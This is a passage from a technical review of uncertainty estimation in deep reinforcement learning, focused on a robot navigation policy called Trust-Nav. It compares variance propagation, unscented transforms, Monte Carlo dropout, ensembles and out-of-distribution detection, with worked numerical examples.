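Drawing weights at random would avoid the Taylor rule's error, but not the errors in the fitted distribution. Each draw takes a full pass through the network, as in Monte Carlo dropout. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from *M* draws has a typical relative error of √(2/(*M* − 1)), or about 32 per cent for 20 passes and 10 per cent for 200. In the worked neuron, the Taylor variance was 130 per cent too high, an error that only a better rule would reduce.

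Bockrath and colleagues reject sampling as too slow and noisy for a robot that must act in real time. Dera and colleagues' timings contradict their further claim that computing the variance adds no computational overhead. On handwritten digits, Dera and colleagues' first-order method took 12 milliseconds per image and an ordinary network took 0.2, so the ordinary network could have made 60 passes in the same time. On radar images, the first-order method took about two to six times as long as the ordinary network. Propagation can require less computation if it ignores covariances between units. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, do this for large image networks with two to three times the computation of one ordinary pass.

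Sampling becomes impractical for very rare outcomes. Thompson and colleagues used a network to predict the size of car insurance claims and asked how likely a high-risk driver was to claim more than 80,000 euros. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 100 million, and it matched the exact calculation only with 100 billion samples.

Even if sampling is too slow for a moving robot, one could use it afterwards to check the propagated variance. This would mean recording a few thousand images, running each through Trust-Nav with several hundred sets of weights drawn from its fitted distribution, and comparing the spread of the outputs with that variance. Bockrath and colleagues compared Trust-Nav only with a deterministic network, so their experiments do not measure how accurate the propagation is. Good driving would not show that the propagation is accurate either.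 Kuang and Lin (2026) point out in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that a network trained with a faulty propagation rule can learn to compensate for it, and may then perform well even though its computed distributions are wrong.

### Errors measured in other networks

Kuang and Lin measured propagation errors directly. They derived exact means and covariances for layers with several common activation functions, then compared their method and simpler ones against a large simulation. The test used 36 random networks with more than one hidden layer, fixed weights and uncertain inputs. When the input variance was large, the Taylor rule's error (measured by KL divergence) was typically about 340 times that of their method. Even with small variances, where a straight-line approximation should work best, their method was more accurate in all 32 cases that gave a finite result.

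*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance for a network with Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. With more layers, the result is approximate because the method has to treat each layer's output as Gaussian, which it is not. Thompson and colleagues report that deterministic variational inference, an established method of this kind, distorts the output distribution significantly after five layers. Trust-Nav has ten layers and uses a cruder rule for activations.

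Thompson and colleagues also show where such errors occur. They trained a small network on 30 noisy points from a sine curve, with no points between −1 and 1. The two Gaussian propagation methods they tested agreed with sampling where there were training data, but underestimated the uncertainty in the gap. A robot that meets its first glass door is similarly outside its training data. But the example is small and has only one layer with uncertain weights, so the size of the error in Trust-Nav could be quite different.

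*Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) provides evidence for the straight-line approximation. It analyses the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero, and finds the approximation most effective in deep networks. But that analysis passes noisy inputs through fixed weights, whereas every layer of Trust-Nav adds uncertainty from its own weights. A leaky ReLU would also barely reduce the false certainty. With a slope of 0.01, the variance of the second neuron in the table would be 0.00002 instead of 0, still far below 0.051.

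For a warning signal, how the variance ranks inputs may matter more than its size. Wieczorek and colleagues tested this ranking by letting networks abstain when their estimated uncertainty was high. The task was to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, and they measured the share of questions a network could answer while keeping its error rate below 0.5 per cent. An earlier linearised method reached 8.2 per cent, no better than the 8.5 per cent of an ordinary network with every weight at its mean. Averaging four samples gave 14.0 per cent, and their own method, which uses exact formulas for activations and corrects the variance at several layers, gave 14.6 per cent.

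This is partly because the variance never affects the mean under a Taylor rule. The rule propagates the mean that an ordinary network would compute with every weight set to its mean, so uncertainty in the weights cannot change the preferred answer. The same holds for Trust-Nav's mean action. But when Wieczorek and colleagues put the Taylor rule for activations back into their own method, the average share of questions answered across six benchmarks fell only from 19.1 to 17.4 per cent. The average calibration error rose proportionally more, from 2.2 to 3.5 per cent. If this carries over to robots, the Taylor rule would harm an estimate of the probability of failure more than it would harm an alarm that only has to rank situations.

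### Unscented transforms

Bockrath and colleagues propose using the unscented transform to reduce the error at activations. It picks a few points that match the mean and covariance of the input, passes each through the activation function and computes a new mean and variance from the results. For a single neuron, the points lie one standard deviation either side of the mean. In the worked example they are 0.55 and −0.35, which the ReLU turns into 0.55 and 0. This gives a mean of 0.27 and a variance of 0.075, much closer than the Taylor values to the exact 0.23 and 0.087. For the neuron with a mean of −0.1, the transform gives a variance of 0.030, compared with 0 from the Taylor method and an exact value of 0.051.

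Dera and colleagues built a version with this transform in 2021, after warning that first-order errors may accumulate in deep networks. Under the strongest adversarial attack (a small change to the image meant to cause a mistake), it classified 66.1 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 51.6 per cent for the first-order version. In a network with ten convolutional layers, the two versions' scores under the strongest attack of the same type were nearly equal, at 71.1 and 70.6 per cent. These figures do not show which version's variance was more accurate. The transform needs two points for every unit, or 1,152 for a 24 × 24 feature map (the output of one filter), and on digits it took about twice as long as the first-order version.

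Its accuracy depends on where the points lie. Kuang and Lin tested two versions on their random networks with large input variances. One typically had about 33 times the error of exact moment matching, compared with 340 times for the Taylor rule. The other had about 2,000 times the error of exact moment matching. The ReLU has an exact formula, which doesn't require choosing points.

### A Gaussian over three moves

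Although Trust-Nav's robot has only three moves, Bockrath and colleagues model the action as Gaussian, a distribution for continuous quantities such as speed or steering angle. Their algorithm draws an action from this Gaussian and executes it, with no step that turns the draw into one of the three moves. Since they describe a mean vector and a covariance matrix, the network probably has one output per move, and the robot probably takes the move with the largest value. A single output running from left (−1) through forward (0) to right (1) would be a poor choice, because averaging a pass to the left of a pillar with a pass to the right would send the robot into the pillar.

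When the robot takes the action with the highest output, the variance alone does not determine how uncertain the choice is. Suppose the outputs for "forward" and "left" are independent, each with a variance of 0.04, and the output for "right" is much lower. If the means for "forward" and "left" are 1.0 and 0.2, "left" has the highest output in about 0.2 per cent of draws. If the means are 0.50 and 0.45, it has the highest output in about 43 per cent. An alarm based only on the variance would not distinguish the second case, where the choice is very uncertain, from the first, where it is almost certain.

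Pedraza and Dera used a softmax in the 2023 system, with the same ten layers and 32 × 32 pixel images. A softmax suits a choice among three moves because it turns three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities describe how random the choice is, and their variance describes how much they would change with different plausible weights. Trust-Nav's Gaussian merges these two measures.

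But the Taylor rule works badly here too. Suppose the three scores are independent, with equal means and variances of 4. Each move then has an average probability of one third, and the rule gives that probability a variance of about 0.30. This is impossible, because a number between 0 and 1 with a mean of one third cannot have a variance above 0.22. Dera and colleagues report something similar for handwritten digits, where the average output variance from their first-order method settled at around 2.4 with little noise and exceeded 5 under strong attack. No probability can have a variance above 0.25, so if these are variances of class probabilities, as the paper's description implies, they can serve only as a relative score.

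Kuang and Lin consider exact moment matching for the softmax an open problem. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid it by propagating means and variances only as far as the scores. They then draw many sets of scores from the resulting Gaussian and average the softmax probabilities. The draws add almost no computation because they do not repeat the pass through the network. For a robot with three moves, each draw would consist of three numbers.

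## Dropout, ensembles and the quality of approximate posteriors

Trust-Nav computes its action variance with a formula in a single pass. Most other work on uncertainty in reinforcement learning collects several outputs for the same input and measures how much they differ. The two usual methods are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely on particular units. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The robot passes the same depth image through its policy *K* times, with different units off each time. In a deep ensemble, the robot instead passes the image through *K* policies that started from different random weights and were trained separately. Training pushes these policies towards similar outputs on familiar images, but their outputs can differ on unfamiliar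 ones, such as an image of a glass door.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose that each pass, or each network, gives a mean heading μₖ and a variance σₖ². The total variance of the combined prediction is

average of the σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

Charpentier and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty with the average of the variances and epistemic uncertainty with the variance of the means. The table applies the formula to three predictions of a robot's heading in degrees, where negative numbers mean left.

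| Scene | Mean headings | Variances | Average of the variances | Variance of the means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty corridor | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Glass door | −20, 5, 30 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 417 |
| Pillar | −30, −30, 30 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 800 |

The predictions nearly agree in the corridor. They differ widely at the glass door, which is the warning the robot needs. They differ even more at the pillar, although each predicted heading is safe. Separately trained policies may learn to pass a pillar on different sides and keep doing so however long they train, so this disagreement is not epistemic in the sense of uncertainty that shrinks with experience.

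The average of the variances is no easier to interpret. In supervised learning, a network learns its variance from the gaps between its predictions and the labels, so the variance reflects noise in the data. A policy's variance is instead the exploration noise that remains after training. Even when that variance changes with the scene, as in Flögel and colleagues' social navigation policy, calling it aleatoric assumes that training has made it reflect randomness in the world.

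### Dropout and the amount of data

Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that dropout approximates Bayesian inference, with each random selection of units acting as a draw from the posterior. Henderson, Doan and colleagues (2017) applied this to reinforcement learning in *Bayesian Policy Gradients via Alpha Divergence Dropout Inference*, using dropout in the critic but not the policy. They averaged up to 50 passes to get a steadier value estimate. Under PPO, the final return rose from 2,155 to 2,790 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, and from 2,342 to 2,608 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, though the Hopper gain was not statistically significant. The method used only the average of the passes and discarded their spread, so these gains are not evidence that the spread measures uncertainty.

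Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reason to doubt dropout's uncertainty estimates. Dropout training minimises an average error over the data, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example a thousand times leaves the average unchanged, so training arrives at the same weights. The designer fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the spread of the outputs stays the same too.

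For example, suppose a network has a single unit whose input is always 1, measurements of the correct output average 1, and dropout switches the unit off in 10 per cent of passes. Without a penalty, the best weight is 1. The output is then 1 in 90 per cent of passes and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This variance is the same after 10 measurements as after 1,000, whereas the variance in the earlier regression example fell from 0.091 to 0.0010. The dropout variance depends instead on the size of the average measurement. It would be 0.81 if the average were 3 and 0 if the average were 0, however few measurements the learner had.

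Osband and colleagues concede that their proof, which relies on exact copies of the data, is "somewhat contrived". A robot's new experience is never an exact copy of the old, and it can change the weights and therefore the spread. But nothing in the method makes the spread narrow as evidence accumulates. A policy distribution with a fixed temperature has the same fault.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already proposed a remedy, which is to learn the dropout rate. Their training loss is

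average error on the data + KL / *N*

where *N* is the number of examples and KL again measures the distance from the prior. The KL term includes a reward for randomness that pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5. The error term pulls it towards zero, because missing units make predictions worse. As *N* grows, the KL term counts for less and the rate falls.

Training by gradients requires a smooth function, and a unit that is either on or off does not provide one. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the switch with

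*z* = sigmoid( [ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) ] / *t* )

where *p* is the dropout rate, *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *t* is a small constant. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a *z* near 1 means that the unit is off. With *p* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.1, a draw of *u* = 0.95 gives a *z* of 0.999, and *u* = 0.5 gives practically zero. The switch still behaves almost like an on-off switch, but a small change in *p* now changes *z* smoothly.

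Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points from a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. These rates are still high for such a simple task, probably because the network had about two million weights and the KL term grows with the network. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly. For a policy, the designer would also have to decide what to count as *N*.

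Learning the dropout rate also doesn't solve a problem that Osband and colleagues identify in critics, whose learning target includes their own prediction for the next state. Suppose that this target has a variance of 4 and the critic's prediction for the current state is an independent Gaussian with variance *v*. The expected squared error is then the squared difference of the means plus 4 + *v*, so it is smallest when *v* is zero. Training therefore makes the critic certain of its prediction for the current state even though its prediction for the next state is uncertain.

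Osband and colleagues propose an ensemble in which each network learns from its own target, so uncertainty about later states carries back to earlier ones. Each network is paired with a second network whose random initial weights stay fixed, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. Training makes these predictions agree where there are data, but elsewhere they differ because the fixed networks differ. Without the fixed networks, if the agent has never received a reward, the ensemble might learn to predict zero everywhere, including in rooms the agent has never entered. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method samples from the exact posterior.

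### Detecting unfamiliar states

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared dropout with ensembles on a grid of 12 by 4 squares with a wall down the middle. The agent trained only on journeys from the left half to the right. It was then tested on journeys from right to left, where it met states it had never seen. Each dropout network made ten passes, with a dropout rate that was either fixed at 5 per cent or learned. Each ensemble had ten output heads on shared hidden layers, and each head trained on a random part of the data. Some of the ensembles also had random partners.

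Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles' uncertainty fell on familiar journeys and stayed higher on reversed ones. Dropout's uncertainty was sometimes higher on reversed journeys early in training, but later it was higher on familiar ones. Learning the dropout rate did not help, which surprised Sedlmeier and colleagues because a learned rate should have answered the objection about the amount of data.

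The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), flagged a state as unfamiliar when its uncertainty exceeded the average on training data by more than one standard deviation. It scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged states that are unfamiliar with the share of unfamiliar states that are flagged. On the grid, ensembles scored from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for a much stronger one. Dropout with learned rates scored between 0.020 and 0.738, with no clear relation to the size of the change. On a simulated moon landing, the best ensemble scored 0.903 and dropout scored at most 0.484.

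If half the states in a test are unfamiliar, a detector that flags every state as unfamiliar gets an F1 score of 0.667, because it catches every unfamiliar state and is right half the time. With that mix, the ensembles' score of 0.674 for the mildest change would be hardly better.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) used three standard tasks and changed the physics or corrupted the images after training. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar observation gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. They also tested DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units.

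They conclude that ensembles work best overall, but they base this partly on the best of several trials and on different changes for different methods. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the ensemble's best score was 0.993. When the pole was four times its normal length, the ensemble averaged 0.883 over five trials and DropConnect 0.880, practically a tie. Dropout's highest average on this task was 0.712. In the video game Pong, the ensemble was far better at detecting blurred images (0.910 against 0.707 at one level of blur), but DropConnect was better at detecting moderate pixel noise (0.699 against 0.647).

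All the methods did poorly on the third task, swinging up a pendulum. Dropout did best, with a top score of 0.727, and the ensemble reached only 0.619. This task is the closest match to a variational policy because it is the only one of the three with continuous actions, and its uncertainty appears to be the spread of the action itself. In the other tasks, as in Sedlmeier and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty is the spread of predicted future reward.

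Charpentier and colleagues (2022) found less difference between dropout and ensembles. When they replaced the states in three simple control tasks with pure noise, both methods detected it poorly. Neither method's epistemic uncertainty fell reliably during training. Two other methods, which estimate how close a state is to the training data, detected the noise much better. It is unclear why ensembles recognised a reversed journey in one study and missed pure noise in another, but the conflict suggests that their success depends heavily on the task and the implementation.

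All these experiments test whether new states can be detected, but a new state may be harmless. In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with the return. With ensembles, uncertainty rose as the return fell, but with dropout it fell sharply between two versions of the grid even though the agent was doing worse.

### Between two clusters of data

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) shows that, in supervised learning, a network with independent Gaussian weights can fail to capture uncertainty in a gap between two groups of examples.

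Suppose a network has trained on corridors 1 metre and 3 metres wide, with the input centred so that 2 metres corresponds to zero. Its output has a variance of 0.01 at both widths. If the network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and independent Gaussian weights, the variance at 2 metres cannot exceed 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, even if it has never trained on a corridor of that width. If the network instead uses dropout, but not on its inputs, the limit is 0.01.

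The reason is clearest for dropout, where the weights of the first layer are fixed. The output variance is then

sum over units of [ variance of the unit's output weight × (the unit's activation)² ] + variance of the bias

Each activation is a straight line in the input, cut off at zero. Its square curves upwards or stays flat, so the variance, which is a weighted sum of these squares, cannot be higher between the two clusters than the larger of its values at the clusters. Correlated output weights would add terms to the sum, and the negative ones could keep the variance low at the clusters while it stayed high between them. With independent Gaussians, the first-layer weights vary too, which raises the limit to the sum of the two clusters' variances. The limit holds only along certain lines through the input space, but no change to the prior or the optimiser can remove it.

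In principle, networks with two or more hidden layers do not have this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that, with independent Gaussian weights, such networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous pattern of means and variances. But when they trained networks of several depths, the standard deviation between two clusters of data was often about ten times too small. When they started a network from weights that did give higher uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed the increase.

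They also tested whether the variance could help choose useful training examples, using data on a ship's propulsion system. Each method began with 5 examples and then added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the example with the highest variance. The table gives the final errors, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | Hidden layers | Examples chosen by variance | Examples chosen at random |
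| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent Gaussians | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Independent Gaussians | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Following the variance was much worse than choosing at random with one hidden layer, and almost the same as choosing at random with four. This weakness can go unnoticed on ordinary benchmarks. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper on the same problem, reports that independent Gaussians did well on a standard set of regression tasks but could fail badly when test examples came from a gap in the training data.

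Farquhar, Smith and Gal are more hopeful about deep networks in *Liberty or Depth* (2020). In an experiment also described in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a network with one hidden layer showed little extra uncertainty in a gap in the data, while one with three layers showed much more, though still less than an accurate sampling method. They tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, whereas Foong and colleagues did not adjust the temperature. Part of the disagreement is therefore about a setting that the designer controls, but that is hard to choose without knowing where the gaps are.

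The limits on one-layer networks also apply to policies, because they depend on the network's form and not on how it learns. They do not apply to Trust-Nav, which has ten layers. The proof that deeper networks can represent any variance doesn't clearly apply to Trust-Nav either, because it assigns very different variances to two weights leading to the same output, whereas Trust-Nav's weights share one variance within each filter. The training results are only suggestive for policies, because those networks were trained with labels and a different loss.

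### When an accurate posterior does worse

A more accurate posterior may not help a robot, because it can make predictions worse on inputs unlike the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this with image classifiers in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely but took several hours on eight processors even for small networks. On ordinary test images, averaging over the samples beat a conventionally trained network by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the averaged predictions were correct 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the conventional network.

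The cause is weights that the training data don't determine. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which means their value is zero. A weight attached to such a pixel keeps its prior distribution, like the weight in the earlier example that mattered only for glass doors. If noise later brightens the corner, each sampled network multiplies that brightness by a random number and passes the result on. Conventional training shrinks the same weight to zero, so the corner has no effect on the output. The same problem arises whenever a combination of inputs is constant in training, for instance when two pixels are always equal.

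Izmailov and colleagues note that dropout, ensembles and independent Gaussians are more robust to such changes. Independent Gaussians may be more robust partly because their fit is too narrow, as in the earlier example of two pixels on the same wall. A narrow fit keeps an unfamiliar image from disrupting the prediction, and for the same reason it keeps the variance from rising.

Trust-Nav might avoid some of this conflict. A weight that played no part in training should have a mean near zero, so under the Taylor rule it would raise the variance without changing the mean action. But Izmailov and colleagues expect noise to be especially likely to break regularities in the training images, so higher variance in a test with added noise may show only that the noise affects the output through weights the training images left undetermined.

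### Work from 2026

Ensembles have since become a de facto standard, according to Zanger's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis argues that their quality depends on how different the members are as well as on how many there are. Small ensembles whose members represented future reward in different ways explored better than larger ensembles whose members shared the same design. The thesis also analyses random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed, random network and the imitation error serves as the uncertainty estimate. Under idealised assumptions about very wide networks, this error matches the variance of an ensemble. A robot could then get a similar signal without running ten networks at every step.

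More faithful Bayesian sampling has brought smaller gains than one might expect. In another thesis from the same university, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart (2026) trained ensembles as samples from a posterior over value functions. These ensembles explored purposefully, but in some environments no more efficiently than standard ensembles. The thesis also tested the usual assumption about how errors in the learning targets are distributed and found it violated on every benchmark, so even an exact posterior would be based on an incorrect model. Priors based on data from unrelated tasks did improve performance.

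A proposal from October 2026 drops distributions over weights altogether. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, treats the distribution of the data as the unknown. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over such distributions. To draw one network, the method invents some synthetic examples, gives random weights to the real and synthetic examples, and trains on the mixture. Repeating this gives several networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. With *n* real examples, the synthetic ones have an average share of

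(α + 1) / (α + 1 + *n*)

where the designer chooses α. If α is 10, the share is about 10 per cent after 100 examples and 0.1 per cent after 10,000. Unlike dropout with a fixed rate, this method takes account of how much data there is.

Vashishtha trained networks on points in a ring and measured their uncertainty on the ring and in its empty centre. The uncertainty score is the disagreement among ten sampled networks.

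| Method | Empty centre | Ring | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet process | 1.41 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| Ensemble with random partners | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.8 |

Variational inference was slightly more certain in the empty centre than on the ring, which is the failure that Foong and colleagues described. The Dirichlet method had an advantage because its synthetic examples covered the whole square, including the centre, which is easy to arrange in two dimensions. For depth images, the designer would have to invent examples that resemble whatever the robot has not yet encountered. If the designer could do that for glass doors, they could probably add them to the simulator.

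The reinforcement learning version, DP-DQN, draws one value network per episode and follows it. Vashishtha tested it on DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the only reward by making 20 correct moves in a row. DP-DQN learned the task in about 600 episodes, compared with about 5,200 for an ensemble of 20 networks with random partners. Without synthetic examples, it failed in all ten runs. Vashishtha had to make *n* grow with the size of the TD errors instead of the number of steps, because thousands of unrewarded steps would have reduced the synthetic share to almost nothing. The designer therefore again partly decides how fast the uncertainty shrinks.

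DP-DQN also needs much less memory than an ensemble because it keeps only one network. One network drawn from a posterior is enough for exploration, but it gives only one answer, so there is no spread to indicate uncertainty. Giving a robot a warning at the glass door would require training and running several networks, as Vashishtha did for the ring.

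## How action uncertainty enters the policy and value updates

Trust-Nav's action variance is meant to serve as a warning signal for the robot. Training also changes the variance after every move, depending on whether the move went better or worse than expected, so what the variance means depends partly on the update rule.

### The two losses

The TD error for a single step is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

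where *r* is the reward, γ is the discount, and *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the critic's predictions before and after the move. In the earlier example, a step forward gave an error of 1.59 and a collision gave −140.

Bockrath and colleagues train the policy to maximise

sum over steps of δ × ln *p*(*a* | *s*) − β × KL

Here ln *p*(*a* | *s*) is the Gaussian log-likelihood of the action taken, which is −½[ln *v* + (*a* − μ)²/*v*] plus a constant. KL is again the divergence from the prior, and the designer chooses β.

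The critic has ordinary weights and minimises ½δ². The policy update treats δ as a fixed number, and the policy loss does not change the critic. The action variance can therefore affect the value estimates only through the actions the robot takes. In the earlier one-weight example, the return from a single action is 10 − 2(*a* − 1)². If the policy's mean is at the best action, 1, raising the variance from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the expected return, which the critic should learn, from 9.9 to 9.5.

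### How one move changes the variance

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the variance is

[(*a* − μ)² − *v*] / (2*v*²)

At a variance of 0.25, the derivative is −1.92 for an action 0.1 from the mean and +6 for an action 1 from the mean. Its sign changes at one standard deviation from the mean, which is 0.5 here. Training multiplies the derivative by the TD error (and by a small learning rate, which the table leaves out).

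| Distance from the mean | Derivative | After a good step (δ = 1.59) | After a collision (δ = −140) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −1.92 | −3.1 | +269 |
| 1 | +6 | +9.5 | −840 |

After a crash, the update raises the variance if the robot made its usual move and lowers it if the move was unusual. In the second case, the policy appears more confident after the crash. This makes sense for learning which actions to try, because a crash after an unusual move is a reason to avoid unusual moves. But it also means that the variance, when used as a warning signal, can rise or fall after a collision.

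Over many moves, the variance grows if actions far from the mean do better than those close to it, and shrinks if they do worse. In the example with the best action at 1, the average push on the variance is −2, whatever the current variance. If the action is simply the value of one weight with a prior variance of 1, the KL term pushes back with a force of (β/2)(1/*v* − 1). The two balance at

*v* = 1 / (1 + 4/β)

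This is the variance found earlier for the exp(*J*/α) distribution, with β in place of the temperature α. The policy loss sums over steps, so doubling the number of steps in each update has the same effect as halving β, but the designer also chooses that number, and it does not reflect experience. The calculation assumes an accurate critic and a fixed β, and a deep network would complicate it. Still, nothing in the loss makes the variance shrink as episodes accumulate.

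Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give two examples where the reward alone determines the best spread of actions. In the first, the reward is the square of the action, so a wider spread always increases the average reward. In the second, a controller must keep a simple system near zero, and the best standard deviation is 0.001, the smallest value they allowed. Randomness only lowers the reward in this example, so training should remove it even if the controller has learned little about the system.

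Individual updates are also noisy. In the first example, the true derivative with respect to the standard deviation is 2, but ordinary estimates from ten sampled actions varied around it with a standard deviation of 2.8, so many had the wrong sign.

### Learning signal, exploration noise and inexperience

Suppose the policy's variance is 0.25 at some point in a building. The robot's usual move may have led to several crashes there, each of which raised the variance. β may instead be large enough to keep the robot trying different moves in a familiar place. Or the image may activate weights that are still close to their prior, as in the earlier glass door example. The robot should slow down in the first and third cases, but the variance alone does not distinguish them from the second.

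Even in the first case, the variance is an unreliable record of danger. It may fall again once training has moved the mean to a safer action. It may also fall too early, which is hard to reverse because the variance determines which actions the robot tries. At a variance of 0.01, an action at a distance of 1 from the mean is ten standard deviations away, so the robot will almost never try it. If that action is the right one, the robot won't find out, so its low variance can't be taken as evidence that the action at the mean is best.

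### When a lower bound becomes an upper bound

Bockrath and colleagues justify their policy loss with Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights give the action "forward" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average policy gives it 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69, while the average of the two logarithms is lower, at −0.92. They conclude that raising the average logarithm raises a lower bound on the policy's true log-probability.

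The lower bound holds when the TD error is positive. A negative TD error reverses the inequality and turns it into an upper bound. With a TD error of −2, for example, the true term is 1.39 and the bound is 1.83. Maximising an upper bound does not guarantee any improvement in the true term. If both sets of weights give "forward" a probability of 0.5, changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the average policy at 0.5 and the true term at 1.39, but raises the bound from 1.39 to 2.41. Training would therefore favour weights that disagree, although the robot's behaviour had not changed. A batch of moves normally includes both positive and negative TD errors, so the total is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

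Bockrath and colleagues partly avoid this problem in the formula they compute, which replaces the average logarithm with the log-likelihood of a single Gaussian that has the propagated mean and variance. This Gaussian approximates the average policy, so the result is closer to the true log-probability than to Jensen's bound. The update is then an ordinary policy gradient, which is valid for TD errors of either sign as long as the steps are small and the data are fresh.

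A second problem remains. With a TD error of −1 and an action at a distance of 1 from the mean, the weighted log-likelihood is ½(ln *v* + 1/*v*), leaving out the constant. It is 1.3 at a variance of 0.25, 48 at 0.01 and about 5,000 at 0.0001. Training can raise it without limit by shrinking the variance, or by moving the mean ever further from the bad action. Fresh data limit the damage, since the robot soon stops taking that action. The danger is greater if training reuses a batch many times or takes one large step after a collision with an error of −140. (A positive TD error has a milder version of this problem, because the likelihood also grows without limit if the mean lands exactly on the action and the variance shrinks.)

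The KL term is too weak to prevent the variance from collapsing after negative errors. For one weight with a prior variance of 1, shrinking the variance to 0.0001 raises the KL penalty by about 4β but raises the weighted log-likelihood by about 5,000. If the activations are ReLUs, the Taylor rule's false certainty can make the action variance vanish while the weights keep their prior variances, so the KL term may not penalize the collapse at all. A large enough β prevents the milder collapse after positive errors.

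Better safeguards include setting a minimum variance, capping the TD error, and limiting how far one update can change the distribution of actions. These make training more stable, but none makes the variance a measure of experience.

### Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

An ordinary critic can misdirect the policy because it gives no indication of when its value estimates are wrong. Suppose it overestimates the value of the robot's current position by 5 points, so every TD error there is 5 too low. The effect on the action variance cancels out on average, but at a variance of 0.25 it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each single-move update, compared with a systematic effect of only −2 in the earlier example. If the critic also estimated its own uncertainty, the policy could take smaller steps when that uncertainty was high.

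#### Gaussian processes

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use a critic of this kind, in work that first appeared at conferences in 2006 and 2007. Their critic is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of all combinations of state and action as jointly Gaussian. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values of similar combinations vary together. Each reward then counts as a noisy measurement:

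*r* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) + noise

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. Bayes' rule gives a mean and a variance for every *Q*.

For a given kernel and noise level, this variance depends on which states and actions the robot has tried, but not on the rewards it received, so a crash and a safe step reduce it by the same amount. For the last move of an episode, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, the variance after *n* visits is 1/(1 + *n*), as in the earlier regression example.

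The policy gradient is a weighted sum of *Q* values, so uncertainty about *Q* makes the gradient uncertain too. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues tested a related method that learns from whole runs and can take smaller steps when the gradient is uncertain. With only five runs per update, the method did better than ordinary policy gradients when it used this uncertainty and worse when it ignored it. The benefit shrank as the number of runs grew.

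The critic was tested on small problems, such as a walk along ten states and a simulated ship. Using it for Trust-Nav would require a kernel that measures how similar depth images are, and a poorly chosen kernel could rate an unfamiliar glass door as similar to images the robot has already seen.

#### The Uncertainty Bellman Equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed how to pass uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. Their equation has the same form as the one for values:

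*u*(*s*, *a*) = ν(*s*, *a*) + average of *u*(*s*′, *a*′)

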